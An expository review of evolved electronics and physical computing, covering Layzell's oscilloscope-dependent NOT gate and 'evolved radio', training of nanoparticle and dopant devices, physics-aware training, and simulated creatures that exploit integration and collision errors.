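The group added several of those requirements and evolved a gate that acts as NAND or NOR depending on whether its supply is 1.8 or 3.3 volts. They tested each candidate on every input change that should alter the output, over a simulated period long enough for stray charge to drain, and allowed inputs to connect only to the control terminals of transistors. Evolution ran entirely in simulation, at one temperature and with nominal supply voltages. The final design still passed later tests at −20 °C and 200 °C, and with the supply voltage 10 per cent above or below nominal. The group then had the gate manufactured as a fixed circuit, and measurements of the chip agreed well with the simulation.

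## Circuits that depend on their surroundings

In Thompson's experiment the substrate was, as far as anyone could tell, the chip. The substrate's boundary is harder to define for the circuits later evolved by Paul Layzell, who had helped analyse Thompson's circuit. Layzell's circuits needed things outside the circuit board to work, such as a measuring instrument on the bench or radio interference in the room.

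### The evolvable motherboard

Layzell wanted to find out how evolved circuits work, which is difficult on an FPGA because test equipment can reach only a small part of it. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, describes a board he built for this purpose, on which an experimenter can probe any wire. The board has a triangular 48-by-48 grid of wires with about 1,500 electronic switches. Up to six small plug-in boards hold components such as transistors, which the switches can connect in any combination. The switches have about 10⁴²⁰ possible settings, and a computer can load one in less than a millisecond.

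A closed switch behaves like a resistor of about 50 ohms, with a little capacitance and inductance, although a designer would think of it as wiring. This mattered as soon as Layzell tried to evolve a NOT gate, a circuit whose output is high when its input is low and vice versa. He applied 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order, and scored each circuit by its total output for the low inputs minus its total output for the high ones. The best possible score was about 140,000. One run started with a poor gate of his own design, built around a single transistor, which scored 32,000. After 470 generations the best circuit scored 97,000 with the same transistor connected at the same points. Most of the improvement came from spare switches. The search had connected the transistor to 0 volts through every path that was still free, which lowered the resistance of that connection because resistors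 in parallel have a lower combined resistance than one alone.

Layzell then started again from random circuits. For about 2,000 generations no circuit scored consistently above zero, and then a near-perfect gate appeared within another 50. It scored about 133,000, although it had no connection to the 0-volt supply line and so should not have worked. Current was reaching 0 volts through the 10-million-ohm internal resistance of the oscilloscope Layzell was using to watch the output. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working.

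The evidence for this dependence is unusually good, because the circuit diagram contains no other path to 0 volts and a later software simulation of the circuit worked when a resistor replaced the oscilloscope. Layzell could also explain why the dependence helped. One of the gate's transistors was connected the wrong way round by normal standards, an arrangement that works best when the resistance on the oscilloscope's side is much larger than the resistance of a switch on the other side.

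The same gate scored almost the same when Layzell replaced its transistors with others, so a transplant test that changed only the components would have suggested it was portable. Another NOT gate, which he evolved with ten transistors available, worked without the oscilloscope but failed if he removed any of the eight transistors it used. Whichever one he removed, though, some other member of the final population still scored more than 75 per cent of the maximum. Similarly, when Thompson's best circuit faltered in a new corner of the chip, a related circuit had worked there.

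### Oscillators without capacitors

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's best-known circuits, which came from a harder task on the same board. An electronic oscillator usually gets its timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are difficult to put on a chip, so Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator using ten transistors and no capacitors.

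Loops of logic gates oscillate readily. A network of transistors oscillates only when the voltages in it lie within narrow ranges, and a random circuit almost never meets that condition. In preliminary runs Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, and the search had nothing to build on. He therefore gave credit for any output signal, even noise. If a is the amplitude of the output and f its average frequency in hertz, the fitness was

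a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (25,000 − |25,000 − f|) when f is above 60 Hz, and a otherwise.

The computer took 20 frequency readings at intervals of 100 microseconds, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest. Their ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady tone and falls as the frequency varies more. The last bracket is largest when f is exactly 25,000. A converter turned frequency into a voltage that the computer could read, and its conversion factor, k, made 25 kHz correspond to 3 volts. Layzell had anticipated one signal that could leak in from the surroundings, hum from the 50 Hz mains supply, and set the 60 Hz threshold so that the converter would not mistake it for oscillation.

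Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator with a frequency within 1 per cent of the target and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequencies.

It is unclear how they do it. An oscillator that Thompson had evolved in simulation produced its slow rhythm from the beat between two much faster ones, but an oscilloscope showed no such beats in one of Layzell's typical circuits. The circuit also did not oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance Layzell expected. The switches almost certainly play an important part, but they are hard to study despite the board's design, because a probe can reach their inputs and outputs but not the circuitry around them on the chip.

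When Layzell swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the output frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent. Transistors of the same model can differ greatly. His 1998 report cites the BC109, whose current gain is typically 350 but ranges from 200 to 800. Engineers handle this variation by designing amplifiers that need only some minimum gain, which takes about four times as many external components. In the search, every candidate ran on the same ten transistors, so designs that tolerated the variation scored no better for it, and selection for 25 kHz in effect tuned the circuits to those ten.

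### The evolved radio

Some circuits achieved high fitness without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory.

A circuit needs an aerial to pick up a radio signal, and an input that draws almost no current, because the wave supplies so little. The copper tracks on the motherboard served as the aerial. They led to an open switch, which has a resistance of at least 100 million ohms but could still let a faint signal through to the transistors. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate also behaved like an electrometer, an instrument that detects electric charge. Their output voltage rose and stayed high when someone brought a hand close to the board, and fell again if the person touched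 earth, which would happen only if the input had a very high resistance.

The hand test supports the explanation of the input but does not identify the source of the signal. Bird and Layzell report no trial with the computers switched off or the board shielded, and one of the computers had to stay on to run the experiment. They write that it "seems" the circuits had amplified radio signals. That conclusion is reasonable, but it has less evidence behind it than the one about the oscilloscope.

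Nobody had planned any of this. Bird, Layzell and colleagues retold the experiment for artists in 2003 in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, but a late editorial change wrongly credited the researchers with arranging the aerial. The journal later printed a correction attributing it to the circuits.

The radio circuits had two separate causes. One was the physical setup, with radio waves in the room and long tracks and leaky switches on the board. The other was a lenient score, based on twenty readings taken 100 microseconds apart. These covered only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles of a 25 kHz tone, so a signal that wandered badly over a second could look steady. The score also gave credit for amplitude, so an amplifier raised it even before there was anything useful to amplify. That credit can't explain the high scores by itself. If Layzell measured *a* in volts, a 50-millivolt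 signal earned 0.05, whereas a steady tone at the right frequency earned 3.

The radio is a case of exploitation as well as a badly chosen score, unlike Sims's falling creatures, where only the score was at fault. With a longer sampling period, the unstable circuits would probably have scored badly even in the same room on the same board. A shield around the board would have blocked the radio signal, but circuits could still have earned credit for amplifying noise. If a nearby machine had emitted a perfectly steady 25 kHz signal, no test of the output alone could have distinguished an amplifier of that signal from an oscillator.

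### A soldering iron and the order of the switches

Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains, despite good laboratory power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. But when the researchers reloaded the configuration onto the board, the circuit worked whether the iron was on or off.

The circuit oscillated only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suggest that this order left some initial condition, such as a charge, that the circuit needed to start oscillating. The most likely explanation is that unplugging the iron sent a small disturbance through the power supply, which knocked the circuit out of a state it could not return to by itself.

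The soldering iron was thus never part of what made the circuit work. The circuit's sensitivity to a jolt in the supply was a weakness, and there is no sign that selection favoured it. The circuit's performance also depended on the order of the switches, which no designer would have listed among the properties of an oscillator, but it is less clear whether selection favoured this dependence. Every candidate went onto the board by the same procedure, so a lineage could have come to rely on the leftover charge without gaining anything from it.

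Bird and Layzell conclude that unconstrained evolution in hardware can exploit any physical characteristic that affects a circuit's behaviour, anywhere in "the entire evolutionary environment". On this view, an evolved circuit may depend on anything, on or off the board, that stayed in place while the candidates were evaluated, such as an instrument, a neighbouring computer or a loading routine. Bird and Layzell compare such circuits to organisms in stable habitats, which can specialise narrowly because nothing in their surroundings selects against it.

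### Pask's electrochemical ear

The search started with transistors and switches and ended with a device that responded to radio waves, so in Bird and Layzell's view it had constructed a sensor that nobody had designed. They knew of only one earlier device that had done the same, which the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

As they describe it, Pask put small platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a limited supply of current. Threads of metallic iron grew between the electrodes where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it attracted more current, while a thread without current dissolved in the acid. Threads branched, competed for current and sometimes merged into a stable network. Pask trained the device by monitoring outputs on some of the electrodes and rewarding good behaviour with more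 current. The reward allowed more growth but did not specify where the threads should go.

Vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution all affect how the threads grow, so any of them could become an input. Pask trained one network in about half a day to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He grew others that responded to magnetism or to acidity. Bird and colleagues have grown single threads with copper electrodes and copper sulphate on filter paper and photographed the process, but they did not repeat the training.

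Pask's device had no genomes and no population, so it was not an evolutionary algorithm in the usual sense. It resembled one because structures that led to reward persisted while others dissolved. Like Thompson, Pask wanted physical effects to contribute to how the device worked, and did not specify which ones.

### The argument that simulations cannot do this

Bird and Layzell argue that a comparable process is practically impossible in a simulation. Their argument has five steps.

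1. A novel sensor responds to something in the environment that the organism or device did not use before, and the experimenter does not decide what that something is.
2. Anyone who writes a simulation has to model explicitly how each stimulus changes the state of the sensors.
3. Simulating everything would take too much computing, so the programmer includes only the aspects of the environment that seem relevant.
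4. The program therefore fixes in advance every possible interaction between sensor and environment.
5. To select a stimulus from a fixed, finite list is not to construct a novel sensor.

For the last step, Bird and Layzell borrow a point from the biologist Richard Lewontin. There are infinitely many ways to divide the world into ecological niches, and only the presence of an organism shows which divisions are niches. Bird and Layzell hold that the same is true of stimuli, so nobody can list them all beforehand.

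They also say that, to succeed, a device must be in the physical world, and its parts must have no fixed function and be sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. Their biological model is the mammalian ear. A bone that once belonged to the gill apparatus of fish later propped up the jaw, and in land animals it came to carry vibrations. Its function could change because, besides supporting the jaw, it had mass and stiffness and touched other bones.

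Bird and colleagues describe the contrast using Peter Cariani's classification of adaptive robots by what they can change. Some robots can only form new combinations of the sensory categories and actions they already have. Others can change their physical structure and so gain new categories or actions. According to Bird and colleagues, evolution in simulation can only recombine existing ones.

### Novelty to the designer and novelty in the world

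The weak point is the claim that a program fixes every interaction in advance. This can mean either that the program's rules determine what can happen or that the programmer has thought of everything that can happen.

Programmers do not foresee every way a creature can use a simulator. Some of Sims's creatures swam by exploiting errors in his simulator that he had not planned for them to use. A sensor could evolve in the same way. Suppose a simulator models contact with walls slightly wrong, so that a creature's joints jitter near a wall. A controller could then evolve to detect walls by the jitter, although the programmer gave it no sense of touch. This example is hypothetical, but nothing in the five steps rules it out.

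If "fixed in advance" means only that rules determine what can happen, then what happens in a laboratory is also fixed in advance. The laws of electromagnetism already applied to the copper tracks and the computers before Layzell's experiment. The evolved radio was new to its designer and used a stimulus that its ancestors had not used, but it added nothing to physics. The terms of this debate refer to the designer. Cariani (1998) defines a device's "epistemic autonomy" as something it gains in relation to its designers, by choosing for itself which distinctions it can make in the world.

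Tim Taylor, a researcher in artificial life, comes closest to a published reply. He accepts the radio and Pask's ear as impressive cases but explains them differently. In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018), he argues that novelty is relative to an observer's model of a system. The extra possibilities in the physical world were "always there", he writes, and a surprising innovation reveals a deficiency in the model. On this account, a simulation could also produce such surprises if its world were rich enough.

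Taylor (2021), in *Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building*, still thinks that physical systems have a large advantage, because a real component has mechanical, electrical and chemical properties all at once. A part that evolution favoured for one of these properties can turn out to be useful for another. Objects in a simulation usually obey only one kind of law. A simulated block has a mass and a shape, but it has no smell or electrical conductivity unless someone has programmed them. This defends Bird and Layzell's conclusion better than their own argument does, because it treats the difference between physical systems and simulators as one of degree. Simulators also contain channels that nobody listed, but they contain far fewer, and these are seldom of a wholly different kind.

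*Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) traces the difficulty of evolving new sensors in simulation to the fact that most programs hard-code the boundary between an organism and its environment, including the organism's inputs and outputs. Taylor's slides, *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, describe an attempt to do without that boundary. The environment was a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to their neighbours. Genomes could act on only one part of the grid, and could only set cells there to 0 or 1. To score well, they had to make distant parts of the grid respond to the position and state of a signal, which they could do only by starting patterns that spread through the grid. Taylor presents the results as preliminary. They also fall short of what Bird and Layzell asked for, because Taylor chose the signal and rewarded sensitivity to it, leaving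 open only the means of detecting it.

Bird and Layzell's position softened somewhat in the article for artists. There, Bird and colleagues say it is undecided and controversial whether a purely computational process can generate new primitives, meaning new basic sensors or actions.

Programs can also make use of things outside their own computation. In his 2018 paper, Taylor suggests giving evolving software access to the internet, where stock-trading agents, for example, could discover new sources of data. In his 2021 paper, he considers a more modest case, a world of self-copying programs whose language includes an instruction to read the system time. If the original program never used the instruction and a mutant did, that would be the closest such a world could come to finding a new physical phenomenon. It would not count by Bird and Layzell's standard, because the designer supplied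 the instruction. But on a real computer, the clock provides more information than the designer has in mind, because the time between two readings depends on what else the machine is doing. A program that began by telling the time could therefore end up responding to the other programs around it.

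## Materials and analog hardware trained through their own physics

Thompson and Layzell did not find out what their circuits depended on until after the search had finished. Other researchers start with a material or device chosen for its complicated physics, and run a search to make use of that physics. Most of this use is deliberate. If the specification is "the output current is some function of these seven voltages", a solution is allowed to rely on anything that affects that function. It exploits the substrate only if it depends on something else, such as charge left by the previous candidate or the switches that connect the material to the computer.

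### Evolution in materials

Experimenters attach electrodes to a piece of material. Some electrodes carry the inputs, at least one delivers the output, and the rest hold control voltages. An evolutionary algorithm varies the control voltages and sometimes the wiring. Evaluation is intrinsic, meaning that the material itself turns the inputs into the output, so the experimenters don't need equations for it. However, they have to measure every candidate on the real material, and they can find voltages that work without learning why they work.

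Harding, Miller and Rietman's *Evolution in Materio* describes a trial with an ordinary liquid crystal display. They removed the display from its driver circuit and laid it on a board with 64 contacts. Each contact could be left unconnected or connect to one of eight lines. One line carried the input signal, one led to the measuring instrument, one was earthed, and five held fixed voltages between −10 and +10 volts. The genome listed the 64 connections and the five voltages. The population had 40 members, and a run lasted at most 100 generations of about a minute each.

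The task resembled Thompson's. The output had to stay below 0.1 volts for a 100 Hz tone and above 0.1 volts for a 5 kHz tone, and the score was the share of samples on the correct side. Some runs failed. The best result was unstable, but its output was on the correct side most of the time for both tones. When the experimenters reloaded a successful configuration, it no longer worked, but the behaviour came back after two or three more generations.

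Harding and colleagues assume that the display acted as a network of resistors and capacitors, which would respond differently to fast and slow signals. They argue that the switches had too little capacitance to produce this effect, but write that more work is needed to prove the liquid crystal responsible. The obvious control would be a run with the display removed or replaced by ordinary capacitors. One resistor and one capacitor can separate two tones whose frequencies differ by a factor of 50, so the task does not need an unusual material.

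Later experiments used smaller structures and steadier tasks. In *Evolution of a designless nanoparticle network into reconfigurable Boolean logic*, Bose, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) used a disordered network of gold nanoparticles. At low temperature, each particle acts as a switch that passes electrons one at a time, because an extra electron on such a small particle makes it harder for the next to enter. A genetic algorithm set the control voltages, and the same network could become any Boolean logic gate. A conventional circuit would need about ten transistors to do this. The University of Twente, in *Darwin on a Chip*, called the result a proof of principle and expected real added value from larger systems. Kotsialos, Massey and colleagues (2014) had already trained a film of carbon nanotubes and polymer to compute Boolean functions.

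The hard gates are XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and its inverse. With a single electrode at a fixed voltage on each input, XOR requires that raising either input raise the output but raising both lower it again, so the material has to respond nonlinearly. Mensing, van der Wiel and Heuer (2023), in *A kinetic Monte Carlo Approach for Boolean Logic Functionality*, simulated nanoparticle networks using established single-electron theory and obtained working gates. In principle, the gates therefore need no unknown physics. Thompson and Layzell, by contrast, never got their circuit to work in simulation.

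Chen, van Gelder and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with a disordered dopant-atom network in silicon*, replaced the gold with boron atoms in silicon, which allowed them to realise all the Boolean gates at temperatures up to room temperature. As Physics World's *Electrically tuneable network learns fast* explains, the device has eight electrodes, seven for input voltages and one for the output current. If two of the seven carry the data, five are left for the search to adjust. Chen and colleagues also evolved the device into filters that respond to particular features in images of handwritten digits. A classifier that used these filters was substantially more accurate than a linear classifier working on the original images. (The journal published a one-page author correction in March 2025.)

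*Space-Charge-Driven Nonlinear Charge Transport in Silicon Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units* (2026) gives a score for such gates. The experimenters fit the measured current with a straight line, I = mX + c, where X is the correct logical output, 0 or 1. The fitness is then

F = m / (√r + kc)

where r measures how far the currents stray from the fitted line and k is an empirical constant. A good gate has a wide gap m between its two levels, little scatter and a small offset c. The formula does not mention how the charge moves, and the search doesn't need to know. Chen and colleagues attributed the nonlinear response to charges hopping between boron atoms, while the 2026 paper attributes it, in related silicon devices, to charge that accumulates inside the material.

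### Gates that change with temperature

Thompson's circuit drifted when he warmed it, which was unintended. In *Polymorphic Electronics*, Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen deliberately included the effect of temperature in the score. They evolved a circuit that works as an AND gate at 27 °C and an OR gate at 125 °C by testing each candidate at both temperatures and combining the two results.

AND and OR differ only when exactly one input is high, so in that case the circuit must output 0 volts when cool, as AND, and 3.3 volts when hot, as OR. At temperatures in between, the output is generally at an intermediate level. Designers usually ignore temperature's effect on transistors as a small correction, but the effect is known and the group's simulator included it. Its use here was therefore deliberate, even though a search produced the circuit.

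The gate existed only in simulation, because no programmable chip allowed such free wiring. It was slow because the score did not include speed. A second gate used two cells of the group's programmable transistor array and changed from AND at 5 °C to OR at 90 °C, but one of its output levels barely counted as a 1. Other circuits changed function with a control voltage, including one with ten transistors that was an OR gate at 0 volts, XOR at 1.5 volts and AND at 3.3 volts.

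Stoica and colleagues suggest using such circuits for watermarks, or to hide a chip's real function from anyone who examines it under normal conditions.

### Which media evolve easily

A search that can use a device's physics may also find solutions faster than it would in a simpler medium. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues tested this in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* with a chip of 16 × 16 configurable transistors. The configuration sets each transistor's width and length and the connections between transistors. During evolution, the real chip steered a simulated robot, and the finished controllers then drove a physical one. When avoiding obstacles, a typical controller kept about 95 per cent of its simulated score in the real arena.

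For comparison, the group evolved obstacle avoidance in four other media, with ten runs for each and a limit of 12,000 generations.

| Medium | Successful runs | Mean generations to success (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor array | 10 of 10 | 617 ± 264 |
| Same array with its transistors bypassed | 0 of 10 | None |
| Simulated array of threshold switches | 0 of 10 | None |
| Simulated array of units with adjustable time constants | 5 of 10 | 4,056 ± 1,220 |
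| Small simulated neural network with time constants and a fixed layout | 10 of 10 | 1,806 ± 513 |

With the transistors bypassed, the network could only route sensor signals to the motors. It failed, which shows that the transistors were necessary. The threshold switches had the same layout and genetic encoding as the chip but no behaviour that unfolds over time, and they failed too. Gradually changing units succeeded half the time, which supports the group's view that internal dynamics help with noisy sensors.

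The transistor array's lead over the neural network is less certain. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the network used a different encoding and type of mutation. An earlier set of ten runs on the same chip had averaged 261 generations instead of 617, so ten runs give only a rough estimate of the average.

Some of the chip's advantage may also come from how configuration bits map onto circuits. When Garvie and colleagues fixed the width of every transistor, the search became significantly slower and got stuck more often. The chip offers 16 widths but only five lengths, and it makes the widths by combining transistors within a cell. The group therefore thinks that changing a transistor's width tends to alter behaviour more gradually than changing its length. A simulated medium could have an equally smooth encoding.

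The evolved circuits also depended on the hardware in two unwanted ways. When the group evolved controllers on the top half of the chip and moved them to the bottom half, all ten failed. When each trial instead used a randomly chosen half, all ten runs produced controllers that worked on both. In separate experiments on recognising spoken words, some circuits scored better the more often they were tested, most likely because charge was building up on the chip. Once such circuits had spread through the population, a new variant would discharge the chip and scores across the population would collapse. Randomly reconfiguring the chip between tests solved the problem. If Garvie and colleagues are right about the charge, selection favoured circuits that exploited a residue of earlier tests, which was unintended even in a project that deliberately used the chip's physics.

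### Physics-aware training

Evolution needs many measurements, and the number tends to grow with the number of adjustable parameters. Gradient descent works better with many parameters, but it needs the slope of the loss, and a physical device has no ready formula for that. One solution is to build a digital model of the device, although this reintroduces the reality gap. *A deep learning approach to realize functionality* (2020) describes training a neural network to imitate the dopant device and using that model to find control voltages.

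*Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2022) describes physics-aware training, a four-step method that uses the device for one half of the calculation and the model for the other. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate slopes in a neural network, works backwards from the error at the output.

1. Send an input x and the current parameters θ into the real device, and measure its output y.
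2. Compare y with the desired output to get the loss L and its slope with respect to y.
3. Use the digital model f to estimate how a small change in θ would change the output.
4. Multiply the two slopes to get g = (∂L/∂y)(∂f/∂θ), and replace θ with θ − μg, where μ is a small step size.

Suppose a device with one parameter outputs y = 1.2θ + 0.1, but its model predicts y = θ, and the desired output is 1. Training in simulation alone settles on θ = 1, at which the real device outputs 1.3. Physics-aware training uses the measured output, 1.3, which is too high. The model's slope is slightly wrong but has the right sign, so the update lowers θ. Training stops when the measured output is 1, at θ = 0.75. The model's error affects how fast θ converges but not its final value.

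With many parameters, a small step changes the true loss by about −μ(∇L · g), where ∇L is the true gradient. The loss falls as long as the angle between g and ∇L is less than 90 degrees, which is a much weaker requirement than having an accurate model. But if the model gets the sign of the slope wrong, each step makes the device worse. In a network of several physical layers, the calculation also uses each layer's measured output, so errors in the model of one layer don't accumulate in the next.

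The preprint *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) compares physics-aware training with training in simulation alone. The task was to identify seven spoken vowels from 12 numbers that describe their sound. The researchers encoded these numbers in the spectrum of a laser pulse and passed it through a crystal that doubles the light's frequency. They did this five times in sequence, with about 250 physical parameters and 10 digital ones. Physics-aware training reached 93 per cent accuracy, compared with about 14 per cent for guessing. Training in simulation reached at most about 40 per cent on the real apparatus, even though the model included the noise and was described in the preprint as "remarkably accurate".

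### In-memory chips and newer training methods

Analog in-memory chips apply similar ideas to more conventional neural networks. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance. When voltages Vⱼ arrive at the cells, the current on output line i is the sum of GᵢⱼVⱼ over all inputs j, where Gᵢⱼ is the conductance linking input j to output i. The chip thus performs many multiplications and additions in a single read, without moving the weights between memory and processor.

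*Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024), a review that appeared in *Nature* in 2025, distinguishes hardware that copies a digital network operation by operation from devices that perform whatever transformation is natural to them. The first kind is meant to carry out ordinary matrix arithmetic, so designers mostly want to suppress the deviations caused by stray resistance, drifting conductances and faulty cells. The review reports that when a device has few defects and no strong nonlinearity, training in simulation with added random noise is often good enough. The noise makes the network tolerant of small errors, so training does not require knowing which errors a given chip will have.

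The experimenter can also estimate the slope without a model by nudging a parameter up and down by a small amount ε on the real hardware, measuring the loss each time, and computing [L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)] / 2ε. Since both losses come from the device, every quirk that affects them also affects the estimate, and a broken cell that no longer influences the output gets a slope of zero. But the experimenter has to repeat the measurements for each parameter, and Wright and colleagues estimate that backpropagation is roughly N times more efficient than this method for N parameters.

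Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train each layer with signals available at that layer. *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck* (2026) proposes one such method for deep physical networks, and *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (2026) proposes another aimed at physical hardware. Momeni and colleagues reported that physics-aware training has worked on an optical network with 10,000 parameters, but they concluded that no method of training physical networks had been shown to match backpropagation on digital hardware in both scale and performance. That network is small by the standards of digital networks, and training is slow on any device whose settings take long to change.

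### Compensation and gain

A trained device may perform well because training compensated for its physical peculiarities or because it benefited from them. Training on the real device compensates for the peculiarities if the device then scores higher than it does with settings learned in simulation. Training benefits from them only if the device scores higher than an idealised version trained and tested in simulation, with the same number of parameters and a similar amount of training.

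The vowel experiment shows compensation, since C is 93 per cent and B is about 40. Without A, these figures can't show whether there was also a gain. Wright and colleagues suggest that training on hardware might produce networks that noise improves, but they call this more speculative than networks that merely resist noise.

Bose and colleagues say that evolving the voltages compensates for differences between devices. A full test would be to move the voltages evolved on one network to another, measure the loss in performance, and then evolve again on the second network. Garvie and colleagues ran a version of the first step when they moved controllers between the halves of their chip.

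The two-half experiment also gave no sign that relying on the peculiarities of one half improved the controllers. Controllers evolved on both halves could not rely on those peculiarities, yet a typical one behaved much like the successful obstacle avoiders from the full chip, although the search took about 500 generations instead of 300. The controllers that failed to transfer had probably come to depend on local details they did not need. However, obstacle avoidance may be too easy to show a small advantage, and the comparison involved only one chip.

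The comparison of media comes closest to testing whether the physical hardware gives an advantage, because the real chip beat all the simulated alternatives. But none of the simulations was an idealised copy of the chip. Simulating the same array with identical textbook transistors would show whether the advantage came from ordinary transistor behaviour or from effects that the textbook model omits.

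### What the material contributes

A further claim is that the material computes something that a plain readout of the inputs could not. This can be true even if the material is untrained. In physical reservoir computing, experimenters leave the material's settings alone and train only the readout, a weighted sum of the material's measured responses. *Physical deep learning with biologically inspired training method* notes that even passive physical dynamics can be used this way. Momeni and colleagues write that any nonlinear physical system with enough dimensions will work. Good accuracy in such a system may therefore depend little on the particular material and a good deal on the readout.

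The first control is to apply the same readout directly to the inputs. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison between their filters and a linear classifier on the original images, and the filters performed better. Ruiz Euler, Alegre-Ibarra and colleagues (2020) used a task in which one class of points surrounds the other, so no straight line can separate them. One dopant device classified 77 per cent of the points correctly, and a small network of these devices reached 94 per cent.

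Wright and colleagues tested three systems on handwritten digits. One was a metal plate vibrated by a time-varying force, with a microphone recording the result. It classified 87 per cent of the digits correctly. When the researchers replaced the plate with an operation that passed its input through unchanged, accuracy fell to about 10 per cent, the level of guessing. Most of the system's accuracy therefore depended on the plate. But 87 per cent is close to the best a linear classifier can do on this task, so the plate did no more than a weighted sum of the pixels could do. Replacing the plate could not reveal this limit because it left only digital steps that rescale each pixel separately, and these cannot combine information from different pixels.

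The other two systems show more clearly that the hardware contributed useful nonlinearity. A nonlinear transistor circuit reached 93 per cent accuracy, using the average of seven networks. Adding the frequency-doubling crystal to a set of digital operations raised their accuracy from roughly 90 to 97 per cent. Showing that training the physical settings mattered would also require measuring accuracy with those settings fixed at random values and only the digital part trained.

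The 2026 paper on space charge reports a direct test of what random settings can achieve for logic gates in silicon. A random search of 10,000 combinations of control voltages, keeping the best one for each gate, found settings for all the major gates without any evolution. These functions are therefore easy to find in this device, and a genetic algorithm's success at finding them is weak evidence for the power of evolution. To show an advantage, evolution would have to need fewer measurements or produce cleaner gates.

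## Errors in simulators and game engines

A simulated creature obeys only the rules in its program, whereas a network of gold nanoparticles obeys the laws of physics whether or not anyone has modelled them. The programmer wants the rules to approximate Newtonian mechanics, but the creature is scored on how it performs under the rules as written, including any errors. If the program adds a little energy whenever a limb moves quickly, a search can produce creatures that rely on that energy, just as Thompson's circuit relied on the delays in his chip.

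### Free energy from a time step

A weight on a frictionless spring is a simple example. Let x be its displacement, v its velocity and ω its natural frequency in radians per second. By Newton's law, its acceleration is −ω²x, and its energy per unit of mass, E = ½(v² + ω²x²), stays constant.

A simulator can't follow the motion continuously, so it advances in steps of length Δt. Euler's method, the simplest way to do this, treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step:

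x_new = x + vΔt

v_new = v − ω²xΔt

If we put these into the formula for energy, the terms that contain both x and v cancel, which leaves

E_new = E · (1 + (ωΔt)²)

The factor is always greater than 1, so the weight gains energy at every step, wherever it is in its swing.

With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a slow weight with ω = 1 gains 0.01 per cent more energy each step, or about 10 per cent over ten simulated seconds. A weight with ω = 10 gains 1 per cent each step and ends the same ten seconds with about 21,000 times its initial energy. Halving the time step reduces this factor to about 150. A programmer who checks only slow motion will not notice the problem.

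Sims's simulator first used Euler's method. Lehman and colleagues report that it worked well for typical motion, but that some of his swimming creatures gained energy from the accumulating errors by twitching small body parts very quickly, and so swam unrealistically fast. Unlike a frictionless spring, a swimmer loses energy to the water, so it gains energy overall only if the errors add more than the water removes. Nobody published the twitching frequencies, so the spring example explains the kind of error but not its size in Sims's simulator.

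The swimmers meet all three conditions for exploitation: their speed depended on the integration method, this effect does not exist in Newtonian mechanics, and Sims was selecting for speed.

Sims's 1994 simulator used a Runge–Kutta method instead, which samples the acceleration at several points within each step. His version also estimated its error and adapted the step length. With the standard fourth-order method, a spring with ωΔt = 0.1 loses only about one part in 72 million of its energy per step, so a creature cannot gain energy from this error.

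### Collisions

Contact between solid bodies is harder to simulate than smooth motion. Many programs move every body forward one time step, check for overlaps, and push overlapping bodies apart. This correction can add energy that did not come from any of the bodies.

When Sims selected for jumping, some creatures triggered an error in the collision code by bringing the corners of two of their body parts together, which threw them into the air. Lehman and colleagues write that Sims patched this but don't say how. On his web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims mentions a reel of outtakes in which creatures found "unexpected methods of cheating".

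Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots built from many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how short its time steps needed to be for each robot. It used shorter steps for robots with more cells, on the assumption that they were less stable. The robots then evolved to have only a few cells, so the simulator used long steps for them. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision, and the force that pushed them out made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

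A simplified calculation shows why the length of the time step matters. A cell moving downwards at speed u can travel up to uΔt into the ground before the program checks for contact. If the program treats the ground as a spring of stiffness k, the cell then has up to ½k(uΔt)² of stored energy. Real ground would have slowed the cell as it sank, so this energy would have come from the cell's kinetic energy. In the simulation, the cell gains the stored energy without slowing down, and doubling the time step quadruples the maximum it can gain.

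In Cheney's simulations, the size of a robot's body set the time step, so evolving a different body size could change the accuracy of the physics. To fix this, his group increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and changed how the time step was calculated so that cells sank less into the ground.

Off-the-shelf physics engines can also have exploitable errors. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes a re-implementation of Sims's work on ordinary PCs, warns of deficiencies and pitfalls in these engines. One such error appeared during the development of NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train robots that evolve as the game runs. Players put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around obstacles, but the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and carried them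 straight up the walls. The developers closed the loophole, and the robots went back to walking around the walls.

William Punch worked with physicists to search for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-tested model of the forces between the atoms to score each arrangement. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the search then found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

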